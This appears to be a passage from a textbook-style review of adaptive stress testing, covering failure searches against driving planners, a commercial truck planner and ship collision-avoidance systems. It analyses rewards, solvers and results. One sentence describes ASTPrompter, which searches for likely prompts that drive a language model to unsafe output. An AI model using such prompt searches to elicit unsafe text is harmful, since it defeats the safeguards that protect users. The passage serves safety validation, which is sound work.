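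They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, in 20 traffic situations each. The table gives the percentage of visited settings in which the five answers included at least three different actions, for searches that used entropy:

| Model | Nearly all settings | About 60 settings, deep tree | About 60 settings, shallow tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
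| Llama | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| Dolphin | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen | 24 | 18 | 27 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the smaller searches are efficient because they give similar results with a quarter of the settings. But 60 settings picked at random would probably give about the same percentages as the full set. A search that was good at finding trouble should do clearly better, and by this measure these searches don't. A later version of the paper adds two random-search baselines for Qwen, with about 120 settings per situation, to test efficiency directly.

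The search stores the five answers and reuses them whenever it returns to a setting. This makes the process repeatable, as fixed seeds did for the aircraft simulator, but it also locks in whatever the five answers happened to include or miss. If a planner chooses one action 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, five answers have a 41 percent chance of including the rarer one.

When the disturbance is text, a language model can supply the missing likelihood. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) rewards prompts that are probable under the tested model and lead it to produce unsafe text.

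For the driving planner, sensor failure rates could serve the same purpose. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest penalizing the loss of sensors that rarely fail. If each type of reading independently goes missing once in a thousand situations, losing one particular type is a million times as likely as losing three particular types, so the penalty should steer the search strongly toward failures that require losing only one. The developer chooses the wording, the driving style and the worked examples, so these have no such rates. For them, the search is useful for finding which choices make the planner unreliable, so that the developer can avoid those choices.

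## A commercial truck planner in 2026: likelihood against failure rate

Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, develops software for self-driving trucks. Torc (2025) announced that it aimed to bring its trucks to market in the United States in 2027 and had joined the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which lets it sponsor and co-author research there. This led to *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* in July 2026, by Warner, Eddy and colleagues, three of whom work at Torc. The paper describes the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial driving planner.

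In the test, a truck drives along a highway and another vehicle cuts in front of it. At every time step, the searcher adds an error, both along and across the road, to the truck's reading of the nearest vehicle's position. The run fails if the truck hits that vehicle. The planner samples many long paths, picks one using a ranked set of rules, and then adjusts it for safety and comfort. Separate safety overrides can intervene. Warner and colleagues ran all this as a black box inside Object Sim, a commercial simulator.

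In random simulation, the commercial planner never collided, while the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that controlled the car at the crosswalk, collided in 40.1 percent of runs. The Intelligent Driver Model's impacts were gentle on average.

### A noise model taken from a requirement

The errors follow bell curves centred on zero, whose standard deviations grow with distance:

σ along the road = 1 + 0.02 × distance along the road

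σ across the road = 0.2 + 0.00625 × distance across the road

If these are in metres, the reading for a car 50 metres ahead in the next lane has a spread of 2 metres along the road and about 0.22 metres across it.

These numbers are the largest errors that a sensor would be allowed to make, rather than measurements from a real one. Warner and colleagues set limits because real sensor noise is skewed, expensive to characterize and specific to one set of hardware. They argue that a truck whose sensors stay within these limits should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

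The "most likely failure" is then the most likely one for a sensor that only just meets the requirement. This helps whoever writes the requirement, because a likely collision means the planner has to tolerate more noise or the sensor has to produce less. It may not be the most likely collision in actual driving, because a real sensor might be far better than required along the road and only slightly better across it, which would change how the failures rank by likelihood.

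The requirement also limits the size of the errors but not how long they last. The noise model draws a new error at every step, whereas a badly aligned sensor can be wrong in the same direction for minutes. Suppose a sensor always places the other car 0.2 metres too far to the left. Each error is within the model's normal range, but the chance of drawing 100 errors in a row that all point left is about one in 10³⁰, so random simulation would practically never test this fault.

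### Two ways to search

The reward has the usual form, with a penalty of α + c × d for a run without a collision, where d is the shortest distance to any other vehicle during the run. In the main experiment, α was 5,000 and c was 1,000.

The solver was soft actor-critic (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, *Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy to earn a high reward while acting as randomly as possible. Unlike the policy gradient methods used for the crosswalk and the drones, it can keep learning from old runs. That helps because one run of the truck simulator took about 47 seconds in the Monte Carlo test.

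The comparison method was diffusion-based failure sampling, introduced by Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn pure random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. Image generators use the same technique. Here each example is the full sequence of sensor errors for one run, and the network also takes as input how close to a collision the run should come. The method repeats four steps:

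1. Ask the network for sequences that bring the vehicles closer together than before.
2. Simulate them and measure how close the vehicles really came.
3. Set a new threshold, which in the truck study was the distance that the closest 30 percent of runs stayed within.
4. Retrain the network on the sequences that fall below the threshold.

The method is meant to produce a varied sample of failures in which more likely ones appear more often. But the algorithm uses the noise model only once, to draw the first batch of sequences. After that it scores sequences by distance alone, so the failures it finds are likely only to the extent that the network's sequences still resemble that first batch.

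### The results

Each learning method had 1,000 training runs before its test. The costs cover only the test runs, on one cloud computer rented at $1.20 an hour.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Mean log-likelihood | Cost per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0 | none | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

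Warner and colleagues write that adaptive stress testing and the diffusion method both found failures in 300 runs, while Monte Carlo found none in 2,000. Counting training, each of the two methods used 1,300 runs. The conclusion still holds, because adaptive stress testing already caused collisions in 87.7 percent of its training runs, at about 1.2 cents per collision. The diffusion method caused collisions in 2.4 percent of its training runs, at 65 cents per collision. The 2,000 Monte Carlo runs cost about $31.

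With no collisions in two thousand runs, we can be 95 percent confident that the planner fails in fewer than about 1 in 670 runs under this noise model, which is a loose bound for a truck. The diffusion method's nine collisions put its true collision rate between about 1.4 and 5.6 percent, so it finds collisions at least about nine times as often as random simulation.

Adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failure, but surprisingly, its collisions averaged 1,380 log-likelihood points lower than those found by a method that does not score likelihood. That difference corresponds to a density ratio of about 10⁵⁹⁹.

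The gap is easier to picture as extra noise. Suppose collisions from both methods take equally long and the diffusion method's errors are of ordinary size, which fits Warner and colleagues' remark that its likelihoods are on par with Monte Carlo's. Then the errors chosen by adaptive stress testing are typically 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as the noise model specifies. A sensor with errors that large throughout a run would not meet the requirement, so these collisions are weak evidence about trucks whose sensors do meet it.

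### Why the likely failures were missed

A policy is trained to maximize its *average* return, but adaptive stress testing aims to find the single best path. With α at 5,000, and assuming a safe run's closest approach is one metre, every run without a collision is penalized 6,000 points. Only 5.4 percent of adaptive stress testing's runs avoid a collision, so its average return is about −2,870 − 324, or −3,200. Sampling from the diffusion model would average about −7,300, because 97 percent of its runs incur the penalty. Adaptive stress testing therefore did much better on the measure it was trained on, even though the failures it found were unlikely.

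In a perfectly repeatable simulator, this conflict would disappear with enough training, because the best policy would replay the most likely failure every time. The truck simulator may not be that repeatable. Warner and colleagues describe the effect of sensor noise on driving as stochastic, and their planner exchanges messages with the simulator. In the Apollo software, that arrangement made collisions occur in some repeated runs but not others. If a disturbance just large enough to cause a failure works only half the time, a policy trained to maximize average reward does better with a somewhat larger one.

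Soft actor-critic adds its own randomness because its objective includes a bonus for the policy's entropy, multiplied by a constant called the *temperature*. With log p as the reward and a very large penalty for not colliding, a temperature of 1 makes the ideal policy draw errors from the noise model, conditioned on the run ending in a collision, which is also the diffusion method's target. A lower temperature favours the single most likely failure, while a higher one favours noise that is wider than the model allows. For a bell curve, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the temperature, so a temperature of 2.5 would be enough to make the errors 1.6 times too large. The paper doesn't state the temperature, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from this.

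Training was also short. The crosswalk network needed 800,000 simulation steps, or at least 8,000 runs, while the truck searcher had 1,000 runs for a much harder planner. Koren and colleagues say the searcher learns both to force failures and to make them more realistic. The truck searcher had clearly learned to force failures. Its mean log-likelihood was −4,506 in training and −2,870 in the test, which suggests that it was still learning to make them more realistic when training reached the limit on simulation time.

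In the same 2021 paper, Koren and colleagues describe a way to find failures with fewer steps in a slow, accurate simulator. They first find a collision in a fast, crude simulator. They then train in the accurate one, starting ten steps before the end of that collision so that the network has little left to learn, and move the starting point back four steps whenever it succeeds. In one version of the crosswalk scene, this found a failure after 15,230 steps in the accurate simulator instead of 44,800, plus 25,600 steps in the crude one. A crude simulator of the truck might produce collisions that the real planner would avoid, but the method abandons a candidate after five moves back without a failure. However, the reported reduction is in the steps needed to find a failure, and the truck searcher already found failures without difficulty.

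Differences in run length probably explain less. Each log-likelihood is a sum that stops at the collision, so a later collision has more terms. For length alone to explain the gap, the collisions from adaptive stress testing would have to take almost twice as long to happen, which seems unlikely when the same vehicle cuts in each time. Length does affect which collisions get a higher reward. With the other car 20 metres ahead in the next lane, even a perfect reading lowers the reward by about 0.7 points per step, because its probability density is below one when distances are in metres. Crashing 100 steps sooner avoids losing at least 70 points, or nearly 1,000 if the program measured in centimetres.

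Comparing means may also understate how well adaptive stress testing performs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) scores searches for the most likely failure by the likelihood of the best failure found, as the original tree search kept only its best path. The most likely of the roughly 284 collisions could be far more likely than their mean. Warner and colleagues don't report its likelihood, but they plot the individual collisions and conclude that the diffusion method consistently finds the more likely ones.

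### Testing the condition on the penalty

Before the main experiment, Warner and colleagues varied one setting at a time, with 300 training runs for each value. The rows below show the four penalties they tried and the two learning rates that worked worst.

| Setting | Runs with a collision | Mean log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty α = 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| Penalty α = 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
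| Penalty α = 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| Penalty α = 10,000 (default) | 96% | −5,360 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 3% | −1,186 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 3% | −1,885 |

In the random walk example, the penalty for a safe run, α, had to exceed the gap in log-likelihood between the best safe path and the most likely failure. The truck results allow a rough check of how large α must be. With readings in metres, every step has a negative log-likelihood, because the density of a perfect reading is at most 0.8. Every safe run therefore scores below −α. The diffusion method found collisions with an average log-likelihood of −1,491, so at least one collision has a log-likelihood at least that high, and any α above 1,491 guarantees that the best path is a failure.

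Penalties of 5,000 and 10,000 easily meet this condition. Each metre from the other vehicle adds 1,000 points, so the smaller two also meet it if safe runs stay at least one metre away for α = 500, or half a metre for α = 1,000. A perfect search would therefore probably return a collision at all four settings. The rates of 45 to 96 percent then measure how quickly the searcher learned within 300 runs, which the condition does not cover.

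The drop from 72 to 55 percent as the penalty rises from 1,000 to 5,000 has no simple explanation. It would be too large to be chance if the 300 runs at each setting were independent, but they all belong to one training process, so a searcher that happens to discover collisions 100 runs later will show a much lower rate. In effect, the sweep has one observation per setting. Delecki and colleagues repeated their training five times on each problem and found that results can vary widely between attempts. In their test of a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, adaptive stress testing had a mean failure rate of 41 percent with a standard deviation of 49 points, which means that some training attempts almost always caused a crash and others almost never did.

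The two large penalties gave clearly less likely collisions than the two small ones, which is some evidence that a larger penalty lowers the likelihood of the collisions found. Warner and colleagues draw the same conclusion. It agrees with the argument about average returns, since a larger penalty makes it worth using more noise to be sure of a collision. But the weight on distance doesn't follow this pattern. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 points per metre also shrinks the penalty, yet the mean log-likelihood fell from −5,360 to −7,340.

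It's odd that the main experiment used α = 5,000. In the sweep, α = 1,000 produced more collisions, and they were more likely ones. The higher value was better only in severity, the square of the truck's speed relative to the other vehicle at impact. Warner and colleagues say the choice of α depends on which measure matters most to the people using the results.

The two poorly trained searchers in the learning-rate rows each caused collisions in 3 percent of runs, about as often as the diffusion method, and their mean log-likelihoods of −1,186 and −1,885 lie on either side of its −1,491. If these means cover only runs with a collision, as the missing value for Monte Carlo suggests, a searcher that had barely learned anything found failures about as likely as the diffusion method's. The two methods may differ more in how far training had moved them from ordinary noise than in which failures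 they can find.

The diffusion method also performed far below its potential. Delecki and colleagues gave it between 50,000 and 100,000 simulated runs per problem, and it then caused failures in more than 66 percent of samples even on the lander and the F-16. With 1,000 runs, its network had trained on only two batches of 500 sequences. A fair comparison would give both methods enough runs to reach similar failure rates and then compare the likelihoods of the failures they found.

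### One pattern of failure

Warner and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing was prone to *mode collapse*, where its failures all followed a similar pattern. Corso and colleagues had earlier got 25 nearly identical failures at their crosswalk, and Delecki and colleagues had also measured the effect on problems where they could compare the results with real samples of failures. Their *coverage* score is the share of true failures that have a generated failure close by. For a simulated lunar lander that can miss its pad on either side, adaptive stress testing caused a failure in 91 percent of runs but covered only 3 percent of the true failures. The diffusion method caused a failure in 67 percent of runs and covered 88 percent. Setting up the comparison took two billion random runs, or 520 days on a single processor core.

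Some of this narrowness is intended, since the method searches only for the single most likely failure. With the truck, though, the search settled on one pattern that was not likely.

To study the pattern, Warner and colleagues collected 300 collisions from the trained policy and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most. The sensor errors across the road were similar in every collision, but those along the road varied more, and their components formed three groups. They converted each group back into a sequence of sensor errors that they call an "eigenfailure", a typical example that engineers can replay. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested.

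The analysis is weaker evidence of variety than it may seem. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average sequence first, which removes whatever all the collisions have in common. Three hundred copies of one failure, each with a little random noise added, would therefore need many components to describe. The paper also calls the diffusion method's failures more diverse, but it applies the analysis only to adaptive stress testing, and nine collisions are too few to divide into groups.

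The trained policy also caused a collision in all 100 runs when the other vehicle cut in five metres closer, and again in all 100 when it cut in five metres farther away, so the weakness isn't limited to one starting position. The result may also be a sign of excessive noise, because noise that causes a collision at every distance is probably stronger than it has to be at most of them.

### Noise in the wrong direction

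To cause a collision, the searcher has to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left. In the replayed sequences, it first shifted the position to the right, which Warner and colleagues found unnecessary. They explain the rightward shift as an attempt to maximize log-probability and reward.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the noise model's density is highest at an error of zero. Any shift lowers the score, and an earlier shift to the right doesn't make up for a later one to the left, since the reward scores each step separately. Ten steps with an error of one standard deviation to the left lower the score by 5 points compared with ten perfect readings, and ten earlier steps with the same size of error to the right bring the total reduction to 10 points.

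Incomplete training is a simpler explanation. Early in training, the penalty for not colliding matters far more than a few points of likelihood, so useless behavior can persist as long as the policy still causes collisions. This resembles the leftover sensor noise in the crosswalk tree search, except that a network can learn to remove it. Alternatively, the shift to the right might make the crash happen sooner, for example by making the truck speed up or hold its lane.

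A tester can find out in about a minute by setting the rightward errors to zero and running the sequence again. If the truck still crashes, the edited sequence is a more likely failure than the original, found without further training. The same edit would work on any other stretch of noise that looks unnecessary, and it might recover much of the 1,380 points.

### The nine collisions

For the diffusion method, Warner and colleagues checked which collisions the truck could have avoided. They counted a collision as unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the truck's limit. Four of the nine collisions were unavoidable by this standard, and they attribute the other five to the planner. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

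The standard is too generous to the planner. To lose a closing speed v within a gap g, a truck has to brake at v²/(2g), which rises indefinitely as the gap shrinks. At 10.7 metres per second, a typical impact speed for these collisions if the paper measures speed in those units, the required braking exceeds the truck's limit once the gap is below about 8 metres, whether or not the truck could have braked earlier. On average, the truck passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, but the 1.5-second warning came 2.24 seconds before impact. Braking at full strength for 2.24 seconds would take almost 16 metres per second off the truck's speed. So some of the "unavoidable" collisions may have been avoidable two seconds earlier, if the planner had known where the other vehicle was.

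By the same arithmetic, a truck that runs into the back of a car at that speed must pass the limit before contact. The five collisions blamed on the planner therefore probably happened at lower speeds or from the side, unless the calculation used an earlier moment. The paper does not break down the 284 or so collisions from adaptive stress testing in this way, and larger sensor errors in those may have left the planner even less chance to respond.

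## Ships in a co-simulation in 2026: acting on partial observations

The truck searcher trained on a single scene, in which the other vehicle always cut in at about the same place. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues trained one searcher on 100 different encounters at sea. The ship under test follows a straight route and has a collision avoidance system. The searcher directs two other ships and tries to make one of them collide with the ship under test. It can observe only part of the simulator's state.

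At regular intervals, the avoidance system predicts how close each of the other two ships will come if no ship changes course or speed. If one will soon come too close, the system cuts the throttle to half and turns the ship to starboard (right) by a fixed angle. When both are threats, it responds only to the one with the higher risk score until the next check. Sitorus and colleagues knew about this weakness before they started, so their study tests the searcher more than the ship.

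### A ship assembled from closed programs

A co-simulation joins separately built simulations of the parts of a system. In this one, the hull, engine, rudder, autopilot, avoidance system, wind and current are all separate programs. Each runs on its own until the next *communication point*, a set time at which the programs exchange values:

u = L × y

Here y lists all the outputs, u lists all the inputs, and the matrix L records which output feeds which input. For example, the autopilot sends a rudder command to the avoidance system, which passes it on or replaces it. A supplier can deliver its part as compiled code and keep the design secret. Engineers can also swap the avoidance system without changing the other programs.

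The searcher can see the values that the programs exchange, but not each program's internal state. Sadjina, Kyllingstad and Skjong (2025), in *Decreasing Risk in the Design of Large Coupled Systems via Co-Simulation-Based Optimization*, reviewed the difficulties for the same research project. They write that most industrial co-simulations don't allow full access to the state, and that controlling every random number, as seed replay requires, is at least challenging. Many also can't save their state and return to it. The common standard for packaging such programs supports saving and restoring state, but each developer has to implement it.

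### Deciding from a partial view

A *partially observable Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process in which the searcher receives an observation instead of the state. The probability of each observation depends on the last action and the state it led to. The hidden state still determines what happens next.

The random walker whose safeguard cancels a second attempt in the same direction is a small example, because the safeguard's memory is hidden. Suppose the walker is at position 1 after two random attempts. There are three ways it could have got there:

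| Attempts | Positions | Probability | Would +1 now cause a failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1, pause | 0, 1, 1 | 0.08 | yes |
| pause, +1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.08 | no |
| +1, +1 (cancelled) | 0, 1, 1 | 0.01 | no |

A searcher that observes only the current position assigns +1 a 47 percent chance of causing a failure (0.08 out of 0.17). If it has a record of the positions 0, 1, 1, the chance rises to 89 percent, and if it has a record of the attempts, it can determine whether +1 will cause a failure. The set of probabilities over the hidden states, given everything the searcher has observed and done, is called a *belief state*.

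Keeping the full history would be enough, but it grows with every step, so a *recurrent* network keeps a fixed-size summary instead. At each decision, the network takes the new observation and its memory from the previous decision, then outputs an action and an updated memory. Sitorus and colleagues used a type called long short-term memory, which learns how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. They trained it with a recurrent version of PPO, the algorithm from the drone tests.

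### Replaying one history or learning from many

Seed replay works with hidden state, but its results apply to only one starting situation. Sitorus and colleagues chose a recurrent policy so that the searcher could apply what it learned to similar histories and encounters.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, had already tried this at the pedestrian crosswalk. Their network never saw the simulator's state. It received the starting conditions and its own previous action, which over a whole run amount to the same information as a list of seeds. They divided the range of starting positions and speeds into 32 blocks and compared four searchers at the centre of each:

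| Searcher | Trained or run | Collisions found | Average reward of those collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | For each block | 21 | −193 |
| Network that sees the state | For each block | 29 | −230 |
| Recurrent network | For each block | 30 | −236 |
| Recurrent network | Once for all blocks | 25 | −148 |

The shared network found fewer collisions than the two kinds of specialist network, but its collisions had better average rewards, which in that study means the disturbances were closer to their expected values. Each network's average covers only the collisions it found, so the averages don't cover the same starting points. When Koren and Kochenderfer let the shared network try other starting points in each block and kept its best result, it found a collision in all 32 blocks, though this is an easier test.

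*Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lytskjold and Mengshoel, 2023) shortens replay in a tree search on a simulated ferry. After a set number of runs, the search commits to the most-visited first action, saves the simulator's state at that point and starts later runs from there. The simulator must be able to start from any state, which many co-simulations can't do.

Training a policy takes a lot of computation. For the ships, one training run took 5.4 days on average with 64 processor cores, or about 8,300 core-hours. It covered 10 million decisions, and a simulated voyage has about six, so training used more than 1.6 million voyages. The aircraft tree search used 2,000 runs per encounter. If that were enough for ships, searching all 100 encounters separately would take 200,000 voyages, about an eighth as many. Training a policy is therefore worth the computation only if engineers use it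 on many more encounters than it trained on.

### Choosing waypoints instead of steering

Earlier tests on ferries gave the searcher much finer control. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel (2024), in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, tested an earlier version of the navigation system of milliAmpere 2, a small electric ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers during a trial in Trondheim. Every second, the searcher set the speed and heading of each nearby vessel and the noise in the ferry's tracking. The reward included the log-likelihood of these choices.

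At first, most of the failures the search found were vessels ramming the stationary ferry, so Vatle and colleagues changed the definition of failure to require a moving ferry. The other vessels still often behaved in ways the researchers call irrational. In one example, a vessel travelling almost due west turns almost due south, towards the ferry, and hits it seven seconds later.

The disturbance model allows such behaviour because it draws a new target heading every second from a bell curve centred on the vessel's initial heading. Targets farther from that heading are less likely, but the likelihood does not depend on how sharply the target changes. A vessel told to switch between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right every second therefore gets the same likelihood as one told to hold 20 degrees left.

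The same study compared choosing seeds with choosing disturbances directly, using 50,000 runs of each. Choosing seeds produced 4,035 failures, slightly fewer than the 4,493 from choosing disturbances directly. The study ran only one search of each kind, so we can't tell how much the counts vary by chance.

In *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022), Hjelmeland, Eriksen and colleagues tested the avoidance system of a small passenger ferry with a searcher that set the other vessel's accelerations at fixed intervals. The ferry wasn't at fault in most of the collisions they first found, so they tried four variations on the search problem.

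Sitorus and colleagues restrict what the searcher can do. It makes its first choice 250 seconds into the voyage and after that acts only when one of its ships comes within 300 metres of its current waypoint. It then sets the next waypoint by choosing a distance and an angle of up to 30 degrees to either side, and an ordinary autopilot steers the ship there. Each ship gets at most five new waypoints, so a voyage has at most ten decisions. With one decision per second, a 90-minute voyage would have 5,400. The ships therefore have few opportunities to weave or swerve, even if doing so would earn a higher reward.

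The two ships usually reach their waypoints at different times, but the network always outputs a choice for each. The observation includes a flag for each ship that indicates whether the choice for that ship will take effect.

Restricting the actions also excludes some realistic failures. A real ship might swerve to avoid a fishing boat and put itself in the way of the tested ship, but this searcher can't produce that unless a waypoint is nearby.

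### The reward for the ship searcher

The searcher receives one of the following:

- 0 if the run ends in a failure, meaning that the tested ship collides or stays too far off its route for too long;
- −C₁ log(1 + d − D) if the run ends without a failure, where d is the final distance between the ships and D is the distance that counts as a collision;
- a smoothness term plus an interception term at every earlier decision.

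The smoothness term is

−C₂ × (c/n) × (Δ/Δ_max)²

and the interception term is

C₃ × ((n + 1 − c)/n) × e^(−|δ|/κ) if the ship can intercept the tested ship,

−C₄ log(1 + m − D) if it can't.

Here n is the maximum number of waypoints (five) and c is the number chosen so far. Δ is the change from the previous angle to the new one, δ is the difference between the chosen angle and an interception course, and m is the smallest distance so far. C₁ to C₄ and κ are constants. The searcher receives the average of these terms over its two ships, except that a failure always gives 0.

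To check whether interception is possible, the program assumes that the tested ship keeps its velocity v. Let u be the other ship's speed and r the vector from that ship to the tested ship. The time t until they could meet satisfies

(v·v − u²) t² + 2 (r·v) t + r·r = 0

Interception counts as possible if this equation has a solution between zero and a set time limit. Suppose the tested ship travels north at 3 metres per second and the other ship can travel at 2. If the slower ship starts 4 kilometres ahead and 1 kilometre to the side, it can intercept the tested ship after 864 seconds. If it starts directly to the side, it can never catch up, so the equation has no solution.

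The paper presents the smoothness term as a log-likelihood, calculated from a bell curve for changes of angle. But the formula subtracts the curve's log-density at zero and divides by its total drop between zero and Δ_max. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the result is

(−Δ²/2σ²) / (Δ_max²/2σ²) = −(Δ/Δ_max)²

The standard deviation cancels out, so the penalty is the same whether the tester assumes that ships turn sharply every day or once a year. Its strength depends on C₂ instead. The penalty also becomes five times as strong from the first waypoint to the fifth, and this increase has nothing to do with how ships behave.

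It is also unclear which paths count as smooth under this term. The printed formula for a new waypoint measures the angle from the ship's current leg. If the program does the same, a ship that turns 30 degrees to the right at every waypoint sails in a circle but gets no penalty after the first waypoint, while a ship that turns once and then sails straight is penalized. If the program instead measures the angle from the original route, the penalty works as intended.

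This reward directs the search towards failure but has no term for how likely a path is under a disturbance model, which was the other half of the original objective. The result is falsification with limits on how the other ships may move. Sitorus and colleagues still describe adaptive stress testing as a search for the most likely failures, but their reward doesn't depend on whether an encounter is common or would almost never happen.

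The interception term rewards unlikely behaviour, since real crews usually turn away from a collision course. It also changes which collision gets the highest reward. Before the smoothness penalty, a ship that aims perfectly earns C₃ for its first waypoint and a total of 3 × C₃ for five, so a collision after five waypoints can score higher than a simpler one after a single waypoint.

The reward could not include a proper likelihood because there was no probability model of how ships choose their routes. Large ships broadcast their positions, so a tester could fit such a model to recorded voyages. The waypoint method would help, because modeling at most five turns per ship is much easier than modeling steering second by second.

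### How often the searcher caused a collision

Sitorus and colleagues generated the 100 encounters with a tool from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. The encounters include head-on meetings, crossings and overtaking. They compared the recurrent policy with ordinary PPO and soft actor-critic, both of which act on the current observation alone. They trained each one five times and counted collisions in the 100 encounters:

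| Method | Mean collision rate | Range over five training runs | Mean training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent PPO | 66.8% | 64–69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO without memory | 65.2% | 58–71% | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 43–57% | 7.1 days |

Memory made little difference. The two versions of PPO differed by 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.4. In the first training run alone they differed by 10 points, which shows why repeating the training matters. The recurrent version varied less between runs, but five runs are few for judging that too.

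One likely reason is that little of importance is missing from the observation. It includes all the ships' positions, headings and speeds, along with the tested ship's throttle and rudder commands. The avoidance system uses positions and velocities to choose which ship to avoid, so the network can largely work out that choice without memory. A system like ACAS X, which builds up estimates from many earlier readings, would be a better test. The memory also gets at most about ten observations per voyage, so it misses most of what happens between waypoints.

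The reward depends on values missing from the observation, including the previous angle, the number of waypoints used and the smallest distance so far. Memory can help the network keep track of these, but adding the three values for each ship to the observation would be simpler.

Soft actor-critic caused fewer collisions overall but found one that both versions of PPO missed in the compared runs. In that encounter, the tested ship was much faster than the other two, and one of them had to approach at a wide angle and then turn sharply to hit it. In two other encounters, all three methods failed because the ships were too slow, too far away or on routes that couldn't meet the tested ship's. A collision rate of 100 percent was therefore impossible. Running several different search methods would find more failures than repeating the best one.

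Sitorus and colleagues measured the policy's collision rate on the same 100 encounters they used for training, each of which the searcher had practised more than 16,000 times on average. They conclude that the policy generalizes across encounters, but the results show only that one network can handle these 100. Testing generalization would take a new batch of encounters from the same generator, but no further training.

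They also didn't count how many collisions happen when the two ships keep to their original routes or choose waypoints at random. The avoidance system is so simple that some of the encounters might end in a collision anyway. And they didn't count how many collisions depended on the system ignoring one of two threats. An earlier version of the method, with a single attacking ship, found only near-collisions, which suggests that the second ship matters. But the new version also changed the reward, the learning algorithm and the choice of waypoints.

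### Reusing the policy on a second avoidance system

Sitorus and colleagues made a second system by changing only the direction of the avoidance turn, from starboard to port (left). With the second system, the trained policy's collision rate fell from 68 to 19 percent. They then trained the policy for another 10 million decisions, choosing one of the two systems at random for each voyage. Its collision rate reached 55 percent with either system, 13 points below its earlier rate with the original.

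The second round of training used as many decisions as the first, so starting from the old policy saved no computing time. A tester who wanted to check only the new system might have done as well by training from scratch. Training on the original system for another 4 million decisions raised the rate only from 68 to 70 percent, which is within the normal variation between training runs.

Memory should help in this experiment, because the policy can't directly observe which system is on board, but the first avoidance turn reveals it. A policy that remembers that turn can adapt its later waypoints. Sitorus and colleagues retrained only the recurrent policy on the two systems, so they can't tell whether memory helped here.

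Comparing two products with one trained searcher can be misleading, as the fall to 19 percent shows. The port-turning system is a mirror image of the original, so it is probably about as easy to defeat, yet it had less than a third as many collisions because the searcher had learned to exploit a turn to starboard. A manufacturer that tested an updated system with a searcher trained on the old one could see a similar drop and mistake it for an improvement in safety. For a fair comparison, the tester has to train a searcher against each system with the same amount of computing.
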